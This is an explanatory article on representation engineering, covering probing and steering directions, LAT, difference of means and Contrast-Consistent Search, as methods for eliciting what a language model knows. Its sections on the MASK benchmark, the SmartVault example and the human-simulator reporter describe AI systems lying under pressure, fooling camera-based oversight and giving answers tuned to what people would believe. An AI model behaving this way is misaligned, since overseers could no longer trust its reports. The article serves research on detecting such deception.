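# Representation engineering: reading and steering what a language model believes, and how far this solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

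## What representation engineering does, and what the latent-knowledge problem asks

Representation engineering is a set of methods for finding how a language model represents a concept internally, and for changing that representation while the model runs. The concept might be honesty, harmfulness, an emotion or the truth of a statement. Researchers use the methods to monitor a model, by computing a score for the concept from its internals, and to steer it, by shifting the internals towards or away from the concept. Zou, Phan and colleagues named the approach in *Representation Engineering* (2023).

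Two years before representation engineering got its name, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how people could get a model to report what it knows when they cannot check the answer. Training a model to give answers that people approve of does not obviously help, because people can approve of a false answer. Representation engineering is relevant because, if a model's knowledge leaves a trace that people can read in its internals, they might learn what it knows without asking it anything.

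### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Almost all the models in question are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, one of the models that Zou and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and uses vectors with 4,096 entries. The vector that a model computes at one layer for one token is called an activation.

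A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after that term is added. The last term is the output of a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. After layer 20, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the first twenty layers have added.

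Because each layer adds its output to the stream, what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. This gives some reason to expect a concept to be readable at many depths. Steering also depends on this additive design, because later layers process a vector that a researcher adds from outside in the same way as a layer's own output.

### Concepts as directions

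Language models mostly don't store each concept in its own "neuron", a single entry in the vector. Individual neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. In the residual stream, concepts also have no reason to line up with single entries. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the transformer singles out the individual axes of that space, so one could rotate the whole coordinate system without changing the relevant computation.

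A concept may instead correspond to a direction, a vector $v$ in the same space as the activations, along which the concept varies. To score an activation $h$ for the concept, we multiply $h$ and $v$ entry by entry and add up the results, which gives their dot product. Suppose activations had only three entries and the direction for "this statement is true" were $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. An activation of $(2, 5, 1)$ would score $1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0$, and an activation of $(-1, 5, 0.5)$ would score $-0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = -0.2$. The 5 in each activation doesn't affect the score because the middle entry of $v$ is 0. A vector used for scoring this way is called a reading vector.

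Steering changes the score by adding a multiple of the direction $v$ to the activation $h$, which gives $h + \alpha v$. If $v$ has length one, as in the example, the score rises by exactly $\alpha$, so adding $3v$ to the first activation would move its score from 2.0 to 5.0. A vector added for this purpose is called a steering vector. The arithmetic guarantees only the change in score, so an experiment is needed to find out whether the model's output changes as intended.

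A single activation has a score along each of many directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses cats as an example. Different cats all score high for "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", and the model's "cat" region is where these high scores coincide. On this view, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, $h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where each weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present in the input $x$.

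All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues define it as the claim that a direction can represent a concept, so that projecting an activation onto the direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The strong version covers all concepts and the weak version only some. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, but they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

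*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) partly explains why a network trained to predict text would represent concepts linearly. It proves that, in a simplified mathematical model where hidden concepts generate the text, the next-token training objective and the bias of gradient descent (the standard training procedure) toward certain solutions together favour linear representations of those concepts. The proof applies only to this simplified model, so it makes the hypothesis less surprising but does not establish it for any real system.

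*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If we treat a representation as the same after stretching the space along one axis, the angle between two concept directions has no fixed meaning, because stretching changes angles. The angle is meaningful if we allow only rotations, which preserve it.

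The angles between concept directions affect steering. A model seems to represent far more concepts than its vectors have entries, which is possible only if the directions overlap a little. This idea is called the superposition hypothesis, and *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the resulting directions as almost orthogonal, with some interference between them. If two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.1, adding three times the first to a vector shifts its score along the second by 0.3. With thousands of concepts in the same space, steering along one direction will generally change other scores too.

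### The top-down approach

Zou and colleagues presented representation engineering as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network from its parts. Researchers in that field typically look for circuits, which are small sets of neurons, attention components and connections that together carry out a task. Zou and colleagues instead study representations and set aside the question of which parts of the network produce them. They modeled their approach on the Hopfieldian view in cognitive neuroscience, which explains thought by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons, whereas the Sherringtonian view explains it by connections between individual neurons. The Center for AI Safety's lay summary, *Representation Engineering*, compares the method to an MRI scan, which shows what is active during a task without tracing the wiring.

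They gave two reasons for this choice. First, finding circuits takes a great deal of manual work and had so far explained fairly simple mechanisms. Second, they doubted that circuits could explain everything even in principle, because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which is hard to explain if networks rely on fixed node-to-node pathways. I think the second reason is weaker, as are similar arguments from robustness, because a network may contain several circuits for the same job.

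The two camps have since become harder to distinguish. Barez and colleagues include steering in their survey of mechanistic interpretability because they count a method as mechanistic if it intervenes on a model's internals and observes what changes.

Zou and colleagues divided the field into representation reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and representation control, which alters it. They cautioned that reading alone can show only that a direction correlates with a concept. To test for cause, researchers strengthen or suppress the activity and check whether the behaviour changes. Removing the activity tests whether the behaviour needs it, and restoring it tests whether it is enough. Researchers extract a direction by comparing activations for contrasting inputs, using several methods that differ in the labels they need.

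Most of the techniques behind representation engineering were already in use. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on word vectors could capture relations of meaning, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". From the mid-2010s, researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to find out what information a layer contains. Shortly before Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues steered language models by activation addition, using the difference between the activations for two prompts. The 2023 paper added a common framework and tried it on many safety-relevant concepts, including honesty, power-seeking, emotion and memorised text.

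The literature grew quickly. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers, many of which use the terms activation steering or activation engineering instead. Their definition emphasizes controlling the model, with reading its representations as the step that makes control possible. Reading matters more for the latent-knowledge problem, where the aim is to find out what the model represents as true.

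### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty, which people conflate in everyday speech. Zou and colleagues later adopted the distinction. A truthful model avoids saying what is false, so checking truthfulness means comparing its statements with the world. An honest model says what it believes, so checking honesty requires comparing its statements with its beliefs.

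Suppose a model believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If it answers "Sydney", it is honest but not truthful. If it has an incentive to mislead the questioner and answers "Canberra", its answer is true but dishonest. The second case is rare because a model that means to deceive will usually say something false, provided its beliefs are mostly right. Evans and colleagues therefore argue that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, while an honest one may be wrong about many things.

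Benchmarks long failed to separate honesty from accuracy, because a test that marks answers right or wrong gives a higher score to a model that knows more, even if it is no more willing to say what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked each model about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They then compared that belief with the model's answer to a prompt that pressured it to say otherwise, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). None of the leading models of early 2025 whose results they charted was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases.

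Ren and colleagues call these contradictions lies. A lie in the usual sense also requires an intent to deceive, which they built into the scenarios but did not check case by case. The benchmark is therefore better described as counting knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that a model makes and believes to be false. A deeper limit is that they establish what a model believes by asking it. This works if the model answers frankly when nothing pushes it to do otherwise, but it would miss a knowing falsehood if the model gave the same false answer with and without pressure.

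Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a public standard, partly because it doesn't require defining an AI system's "belief". They also feared that honesty checks would encourage what they call strategic delusion, in which a system rewarded for a falsehood comes to believe it and so passes the check. But people can enforce truthfulness only where they can find out what is true, and the latent-knowledge problem concerns the cases where they can't.

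### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem using an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The building is full of sensors and of machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's main part is a predictor, which takes in what the camera has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

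A video can look right even when the diamond is gone. A sequence of actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a copy, or might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. Because the search selects for how the video looks, it doesn't favor plans that keep the diamond safe over plans that produce a convincing fake. More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough system could find plans that defeat those too.

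Yet the predictor seems to have the missing information. To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the theft, it must somehow have taken the tampering into account. Information that a model has and uses but does not report is called latent knowledge. If people could get the predictor to say truthfully whether the diamond is still there, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

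So Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a component that answers questions about what the predictor knows. In the simplest design, it is a second output on the predictor's network and shares the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. People train the reporter on situations they fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it will keep answering correctly in situations they do not understand.

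Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a web of variables in which some depend on others. The two nets may have different variables. For example, the predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is. Training might produce the reporter they want, the direct translator, which answers from what the predictor represents as true. In this example, it would go through the predictor's points, find the diamond, and report its location.

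They fear the human simulator, a reporter that takes only the actions and the video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that conclusion as its answer. The table shows how the two reporters respond when asked whether the diamond is in the vault.

| Situation | Is it there? | A person watching concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
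| Clumsy theft in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a faked camera image | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the first two situations can supply reliable training data, because they are the only ones in which people know the right answer. In these situations, both reporters give the correct answer, which is also the person's conclusion. The reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and the data does not favour either one. If a person mislabels an example, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake, while the direct translator's correct answer is counted as an error.

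Collecting harder examples extends what people can check, but the two reporters still agree on everything within that range. Christiano and colleagues consider letting one person operate the vault and try to fool another, with the operator supplying the labels. If the operator exploits one software flaw out of a hundred, an observer may well miss it, and a reporter that imitates the observer would then give wrong answers in training. But a more thorough simulator, which checks for every flaw a person could have thought of, would still answer correctly. They find the same pattern if AI assistants teach people new science before the labelling starts, because the simulator then imitates the better-informed person and fails only where the predictor relies on something that even that person does not understand.

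These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They do not claim that ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and they allow that the simple approach may work in practice. But they argue that people could not tell whether it had worked, because the two reporters give different answers only where nobody can check them.

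The direct translator is honest in the sense used by Evans and colleagues, but not necessarily truthful. If the predictor is wrong about the diamond, the translator will be wrong too. A solution to the problem has to report the model's own view, and only on what Christiano and colleagues call narrow questions, where the answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood the situation.

### Why reading activations looked like an answer

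Christiano and colleagues decline to define knowledge formally, but they list signs that a model has it. One is that some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and that this correlation helps explain why the model performs well. Probes are designed to find very nearly this kind of feature. Christiano and colleagues also mention interpretability as something that might make the problem easy in practice. Evans and colleagues had speculated in the same year about something like a lie detector for AI systems.

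Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested the idea experimentally in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They observed that common training objectives can lead a model to produce false output. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their errors, and one trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters cannot detect. The model may still represent the truth internally, because truth is useful for many tasks. Burns and colleagues therefore searched the activations for it without using the model's answers or human labels, and described the goal as finding "what language models know, distinct from what they say". Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, restated the problem as finding patterns in a network's activations that robustly track the true state of the world, even when the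 network's output is untrusted. More recent work trains separate decoders to answer questions about activations in ordinary language, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) places this work in the same line of research.

Reading activations is attractive because it does not depend on the model answering truthfully. Regardless of how training has changed the SmartVault's answers, the predictor still has to represent the theft somewhere in order to predict the video. A dot product with the activations is computed from outside, so it does not pass through the part of the system that produces the answers. A model could defeat the reading only by changing how it represents the fact, which is different from giving a false answer and perhaps harder.

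However, a probe is itself a reporter, and someone has to choose its direction. If they choose it using examples that people have labelled, a direction for "a person would conclude that this is true" fits those examples just as well as a direction for "this is true".

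## Extracting a direction from activations

Zou and colleagues choose the direction with a three-step procedure they call Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT). They give the model text that involves the concept, record the activations, and fit a linear model that predicts the concept from those activations. The fit can only pick up differences that the text produced and the recording captured.

### Writing the stimulus and the task

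A stimulus is a piece of text, such as a question with a proposed answer. For truthfulness, LAT places the stimulus in a template that begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following" and ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness is". To predict the next word, the model has to take account of how truthful the stimulus is, so the activation at that point should carry that information. Zou and colleagues tested the effect of using a template on pairs of everyday scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. Accuracy at picking the more pleasant scenario fell sharply when the model was given only the stimulus.

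The stimuli need no labels at this stage, and the model can write them itself. Zou and colleagues consider this an advantage because labels contain the annotators' mistakes, which matter most if the model knows more than the annotators.

Lying needs a different set-up because it is something a model does, not a property of a text. Zou and colleagues call such processes functions. To extract one, they run the same question and response through a chat model twice, once with an instruction to carry out the function and once with a reference instruction. Only the instruction varies, whereas to extract a concept they vary the text to be judged. For honesty, the responses were true statements from an existing dataset, and the instructions told the model to be honest or dishonest. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) adds another category,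 the task, which is a particular user request. Amplifying a task's representation might help the model complete it.

A contrast pair is two inputs that differ only in the concept. Wehner and colleagues recommend using such pairs when they are available, because unmatched sets may also differ in topic, length or style. Even matched pairs can contain a confounder. In one common format, the input is a question with two answers marked A and B, followed by one of the letters. If A is always the honest answer, the direction may only separate the two letters, so researchers randomize which letter marks the honest answer.

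### Collecting activations

For a concept $c$, LAT collects one activation per stimulus:

$$A_c = \{h(T_c(s_1)), \dots, h(T_c(s_n))\}$$

Here $T_c(s_i)$ is the template filled with stimulus $s_i$, and $h(x)$ is the model's activation at a chosen layer for the last token of the text $x$. For a function $f$, LAT collects two sets, one for each instruction:

$$A_f^{+} = \{h(T_f^{+}(q_i, a_i^k))\}, \qquad A_f^{-} = \{h(T_f^{-}(q_i, a_i^k))\}$$

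The template $T_f^{+}$ contains the instruction to carry out the function, and $T_f^{-}$ contains the reference instruction. $a_i^k$ is the response to question $q_i$, cut off after $k$ tokens. Since $k$ runs from 1 to the full length of the response, a 40-token response yields 40 activations under each instruction. The method uses every token because a model told to lie has to keep lying throughout the response, whereas rating a text requires a judgement only at the end.

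Zou and colleagues use the last token by default. For concepts, the main alternative is the token that names the concept in the template. In the test with pleasant scenarios, the "happiness" token gave high accuracy in the middle layers, and the last token did so in both the middle and later layers. Other researchers average the activations over all the tokens in a text.

Researchers usually choose a layer by computing a direction at every layer and keeping the one that does best on a few labelled examples. The middle layers tend to work best. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) found that steering a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model worked best around layer 13. Steering also worked better with activations from the residual stream than with the separate outputs of the attention and MLP steps.

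LAT typically needs between 5 and 128 examples. This can be enough because the model has already learned the concept and the researcher only has to locate it. More examples help average out accidental differences. Some early work used a single pair of prompts, but Wehner and colleagues report that larger datasets produced better directions.

### Fitting the linear model

LAT's default linear model is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA first subtracts the mean $\bar d$ from every vector $d_i$ and then solves

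$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i \big(v \cdot (d_i - \bar d)\big)^2$$

LAT uses the solution, the first principal component, as the reading vector. PCA does not use labels. Each $d_i$ is the difference between two activations, scaled to length one. For concepts, the difference is $A_c^{(i)} - A_c^{(j)}$, with stimuli paired at random by default. For functions, it is $(-1)^i(A_f^{+(i)} - A_f^{-(i)})$, where the factor $(-1)^i$ reverses every other difference.

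A two-dimensional example shows why LAT takes differences and why it reverses half of them. Suppose that the first entry of each activation reflects honesty and the second reflects the topic. A model discusses three topics, first under an honest instruction and then under a dishonest one:

| Topic | Honest | Dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Second | (3, 5) | (1, 5) | (2, 0) |
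| Third | (3, 9) | (1, 9) | (2, 0) |

PCA on the six raw points first subtracts their mean, (2, 5). The first entries are then 1 or −1, with a variance of 1, and the second entries are −4, 0 or 4, with a variance of about 10.7. The two entries are uncorrelated, so the first principal component is (0, 1), the topic axis. The honest and dishonest versions of each topic have the same score on this axis, so it is useless for detecting dishonesty.

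Subtracting within each pair removes the topic and leaves three differences, all equal to (2, 0). However, PCA begins by subtracting the mean, which is also (2, 0), so all three become zero and no direction has the greatest variance. Flipping the sign of the second difference gives (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (2, 0). These vary only in the first entry, so PCA returns the honesty axis. Scaling the differences to length one does not change the result.

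PCA determines $v$ only up to sign, so it might return (1, 0) or (−1, 0). We need labelled examples to choose the sign. With (1, 0), the honest points score 3 and the dishonest ones score 1, so we keep this sign to make higher scores mean more honest. A new activation of (2.6, 8) scores $2.6 \times 1 + 8 \times 0 = 2.6$. We classify it as honest because its score is above 2, the midpoint between the two groups.

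Zou and colleagues describe LAT as unsupervised, but it uses labels to set the sign of the direction and usually to pick the layer. For functions such as honesty, the two instructions also act as labels. The honesty vector classified held-out examples with over 90 percent accuracy, but it was separating examples where the model was told to be honest from examples where it was told to be dishonest. This does not establish that the vector tracks what the model believes.

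Random pairing, the default for concepts, is riskier than matched pairing. In the example, if we take all fifteen pairs of points and scale the differences to length one, about 74 percent of their variation still lies along the topic axis. Random pairs therefore work only if the concept is already the largest source of variation in the activations. The template presumably helps make it so. With the pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, Zou and colleagues found that a single component dominated even the raw activations.

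### Difference of means and logistic regression

With labels for every example, there is a simpler method. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{j} h_j^{-}$$

In the example, this is (3, 5) − (1, 5) = (2, 0). The direction is the same as before, but its sign is now fixed and its length equals the gap between the groups, which is useful for steering. Im and Li proved that adding this vector to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. The result follows from a basic property of averages. Closeness in activation space does not guarantee that the model will behave as intended.

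Im and Li also argue against applying PCA to differences. They point out that if every pair differs by the same vector, the first principal component is undefined. This is the unreversed case in the example above. Their formula leaves out the factor $(-1)^i$, which reverses every other difference and would let PCA recover the shared vector. In their experiments, difference of means beat PCA on all seven behaviours they tested with multiple-choice questions. On corrigibility, the steered model gave the intended answer an average probability of 85.7 percent with difference of means and 64.3 percent with PCA. They also observed that the positive and negative activations differed along a line nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector, as would be expected if the reversal were missing. If their code follows their formula, the comparison is weak evidence about LAT as Zou and colleagues define it.

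*EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, also omits the reversal in its formula for PCA on differences. It gives a variant that avoids the problem by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both members. In the example, this turns the first pair into (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which preserves the variation along the honesty axis.

Logistic regression fits a weight vector $w$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h)$, a number between 0 and 1, comes as close as possible to the label, and uses $w$ as the direction. This direction can separate the groups better than the difference of means while showing less clearly what differs between them. Suppose an activation had two entries, the first holding honesty plus random noise and the second holding the same noise alone. Logistic regression would subtract the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and gives a direction of (1,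 −1). Difference of means would give roughly (1, 0), because honesty never affects the second entry. The direction (1, −1) detects honesty better, but adding it to an activation would also shift the second entry, which holds only noise.

Zou and colleagues compared methods for extracting a direction on pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, using the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Logistic regression classified most accurately, but adding or subtracting its direction barely changed the model's text. Difference of means did best across three tests: classifying, steering, and checking whether accuracy fell after the direction was removed. PCA and K-means also did well. The K-means method sorts unlabelled activations into two clusters and subtracts one centre from the other.

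Logistic regression has another weakness with small samples. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always separate a hundred points perfectly, whatever their labels. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the classifier has found the concept, so researchers must test it on held-out examples.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per task and 144 training examples per concept. Difference of means was among the best methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept. LAT did better than chance but was not competitive. However, Wu and colleagues paired activations at random and used no template, and their positive and negative examples answered different instructions. The concept may therefore not have been the main source of variation, so I think the result shows how much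 LAT depends on its first step.

The choice between methods that use labels may matter less for reading activations than these contrasts suggest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how well positive and negative activations separated on 36 datasets, with 500 training examples of each kind. Datasets whose activations separated well along the difference of means also tended to separate well along the logistic regression direction.

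### Reading truthfulness in Llama 2

The best-known early result for LAT comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the version that Zou and colleagues used, the model picks the one true answer from several. Standard scoring selects the answer that the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, so a misconception can win simply because people write it often.

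They compared this with two alternatives. In the first, they asked the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high". They gave the steps values from −1 to 1 and averaged these values, weighted by the probability the model gave each step. In the second, they scored each answer with a LAT reading vector for truthfulness.

TruthfulQA does not allow training on its questions, so the vectors came from three other sources. The first was 50 examples from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The second was five question-answer pairs of varying truthfulness written by the 13-billion-parameter model. The third was the six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with a true answer and a false one written by the model. A few labelled examples from the same sources determined the sign and the layer. The table gives accuracy in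 percent for the three Llama 2 chat models.

| Model size (parameters) | Standard scoring | Asking for a rating | LAT, ARC examples | LAT, model-written examples | LAT, sample questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 |

For the largest model, the reading vector raised accuracy from 29.9 to as much as 69.8 percent. But asking the model to rate the answers raised it to 59.2 percent, nearly three-quarters of the way. Most of what standard scoring missed was therefore not latent knowledge in the SmartVault sense, because the model would report it if asked plainly. Zou and colleagues interpret the low standard scores as largely a sign of dishonesty, with the model knowingly giving answers that depart from its internal concept of truth. That interpretation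 seems too strong. A model can assign high probability to a misconception without asserting it, and when asked to judge the answers, the same model was often right.

The advantage of reading over asking also depended on the model. It was large for the smallest model, where asking gained only about one point. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the vector from the ARC examples did slightly worse than asking. That model's score with the sample questions also depended on the layer. It was 54.2 percent at the layer chosen in advance and 64.2 percent at the layer that did best on the test.

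Reading had a clearer advantage over asking in some conditions when the prompt was misleading. Zou and colleagues added a sentence in which the user made a random guess at the answer. For the 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 59.2 to 48.2 percent when they asked the model, and from 64.3 to 58.1 percent when they used a vector trained on ARC and read at the last token. The 13-billion-parameter model's last-token reading fell from 49.7 to 37.8 percent, about as much as its ratings did. Reading the same model at the "truth" token of the template almost removed the effect (56.8 to 56.2 percent). The user's guess may have more influence at the last token because the model prepares its reply there.

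These 2023 results, on models that are now several generations old, show that a direction found with a handful of examples could transfer to questions designed to mislead. However, people already knew the answers to those questions. Steering the same models towards honesty is a separate experiment.

### Extraction methods since 2023

The basic methods are still in use. Bartoszcze and colleagues say that in practice the final step of LAT is either PCA or a supervised linear probe, and Wehner and colleagues describe difference of means as popular. *Dialz* (2025), a software toolkit for steering vectors, uses PCA by default and offers difference of means as the alternative. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark, includes LAT with randomly paired activations and reads the last token by default. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) suggests, for cases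 without matched pairs, subtracting the mean activation over the whole dataset from the mean over the examples that show the behaviour.

Researchers have varied the inputs more than the calculation that extracts the direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives the model an aligned system prompt and a malicious one, and lets it write its own response under each. LAT's function set-up instead uses a fixed response that the model might never have produced. The 2026 method averages the activations over each response and fits a logistic regression. It then rescales the resulting vector to match the distance between the two groups, which addresses Im and Li's objection that a classifier's weights have the wrong length for steering.

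Other work relaxes the assumption of a single straight direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) includes a method that fits a nonlinear predictor to the activations, then takes the direction to which its predictions are most sensitive. For concepts with more than two values, *MAxBench* (2026) compares methods that recover several directions at once. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) still lists difference of means and PCA among steering methods, along with many newer ones, some of which rotate activations instead of adding a vector to them.

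No method of fitting a direction works best in every case. *SwordBench* (2026) tested steering on an image model's representations, where LAT did best on watermarked pictures and PCA did best on pictures with added noise and blur. Standard classifiers such as logistic regression detected the concepts better but had difficulty steering perfectly.

Difference of means and logistic regression both need examples labeled positive or negative. Labeling is easy when the examples differ in their instructions, because the researcher knows which prompt the model received. It is much harder when the label is the truth of a statement nobody can check, which is why Burns and colleagues looked for a direction using logical consistency instead of labels.

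## Finding labels for truth when people cannot check the answer

Latent knowledge matters most when nobody can tell which statements are true. If people labelled the SmartVault's hard cases by how the video looked, they would be training a human simulator. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, add that the label should record what the model knows, rather than what people know or what they think the model knows, and that there is no well-defined way to establish this.

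Researchers have tried two main approaches to this problem. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels and searches for a direction whose scores have the properties expected of truth. Easy-to-hard generalization fits a direction to questions that people can answer and then applies it to questions they can't.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known unsupervised method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in 2022. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to one. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model to have this property.

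CCS writes each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes $x^+$, which ends in "Yes", and $x^-$, which ends in "No". The model processes both texts, and CCS records an activation $\phi$ for each. The two activations differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because the texts end in different words. A direction for "ends in Yes" would give opposite scores in every pair and would look perfectly consistent. CCS therefore normalises the two groups separately, subtracting the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No":

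$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Whatever the final word adds to every activation in its group cancels out, but the effect of truth remains as long as "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others.

A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$. Training chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the average over all pairs of

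$$L = \underbrace{\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The table works this out for four probes and a single pair.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

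Without the confidence term, the probe that always outputs 0.5 would have the lowest loss. To answer a question, CCS averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85, which means "Yes". Swapping the two probabilities gives the same loss but changes the answer to "No", so the loss does not determine which end of the direction represents truth. Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set, which requires labels, though they also described how conjunctions could in principle be used to choose the assignment.

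"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models of the time and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and completing stories. The averages exclude one model because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. Choosing the answer the model rated more probable, after correcting for any general bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2 percent. Logistic regression trained on the activations with labels reached 83.7 percent, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS missed.

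A more relevant test for latent knowledge is whether CCS stays accurate when the model's output is wrong. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. CCS therefore seems to have recovered correct answers that the model did not output. But a prefix of correctly answered questions affected models in much the same way, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than imitation of the errors. Burns and colleagues did not test deliberate deception because they knew of no suitable test.

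### Other features that fit the loss

Farquhar and colleagues had hoped to use CCS but ended up arguing against it. They proved that its loss cannot distinguish truth from an arbitrary property of the questions. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has an even number of words and 0 otherwise, and take a probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The consistency term is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term is also 0, because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is 0. So a probe that answers "Yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of words has the lowest possible loss.

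A second theorem shows that, for any probe and any set of desired answers, another probe gives those answers at exactly the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the desired one, the new probe subtracts both probabilities from one, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum goes from 0.1 above one to 0.1 below it, which leaves the consistency term unchanged. The original confidence term favours low probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that takes the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$ and their complements. The swap doesn't change that set of four numbers, so this term stays the same too.

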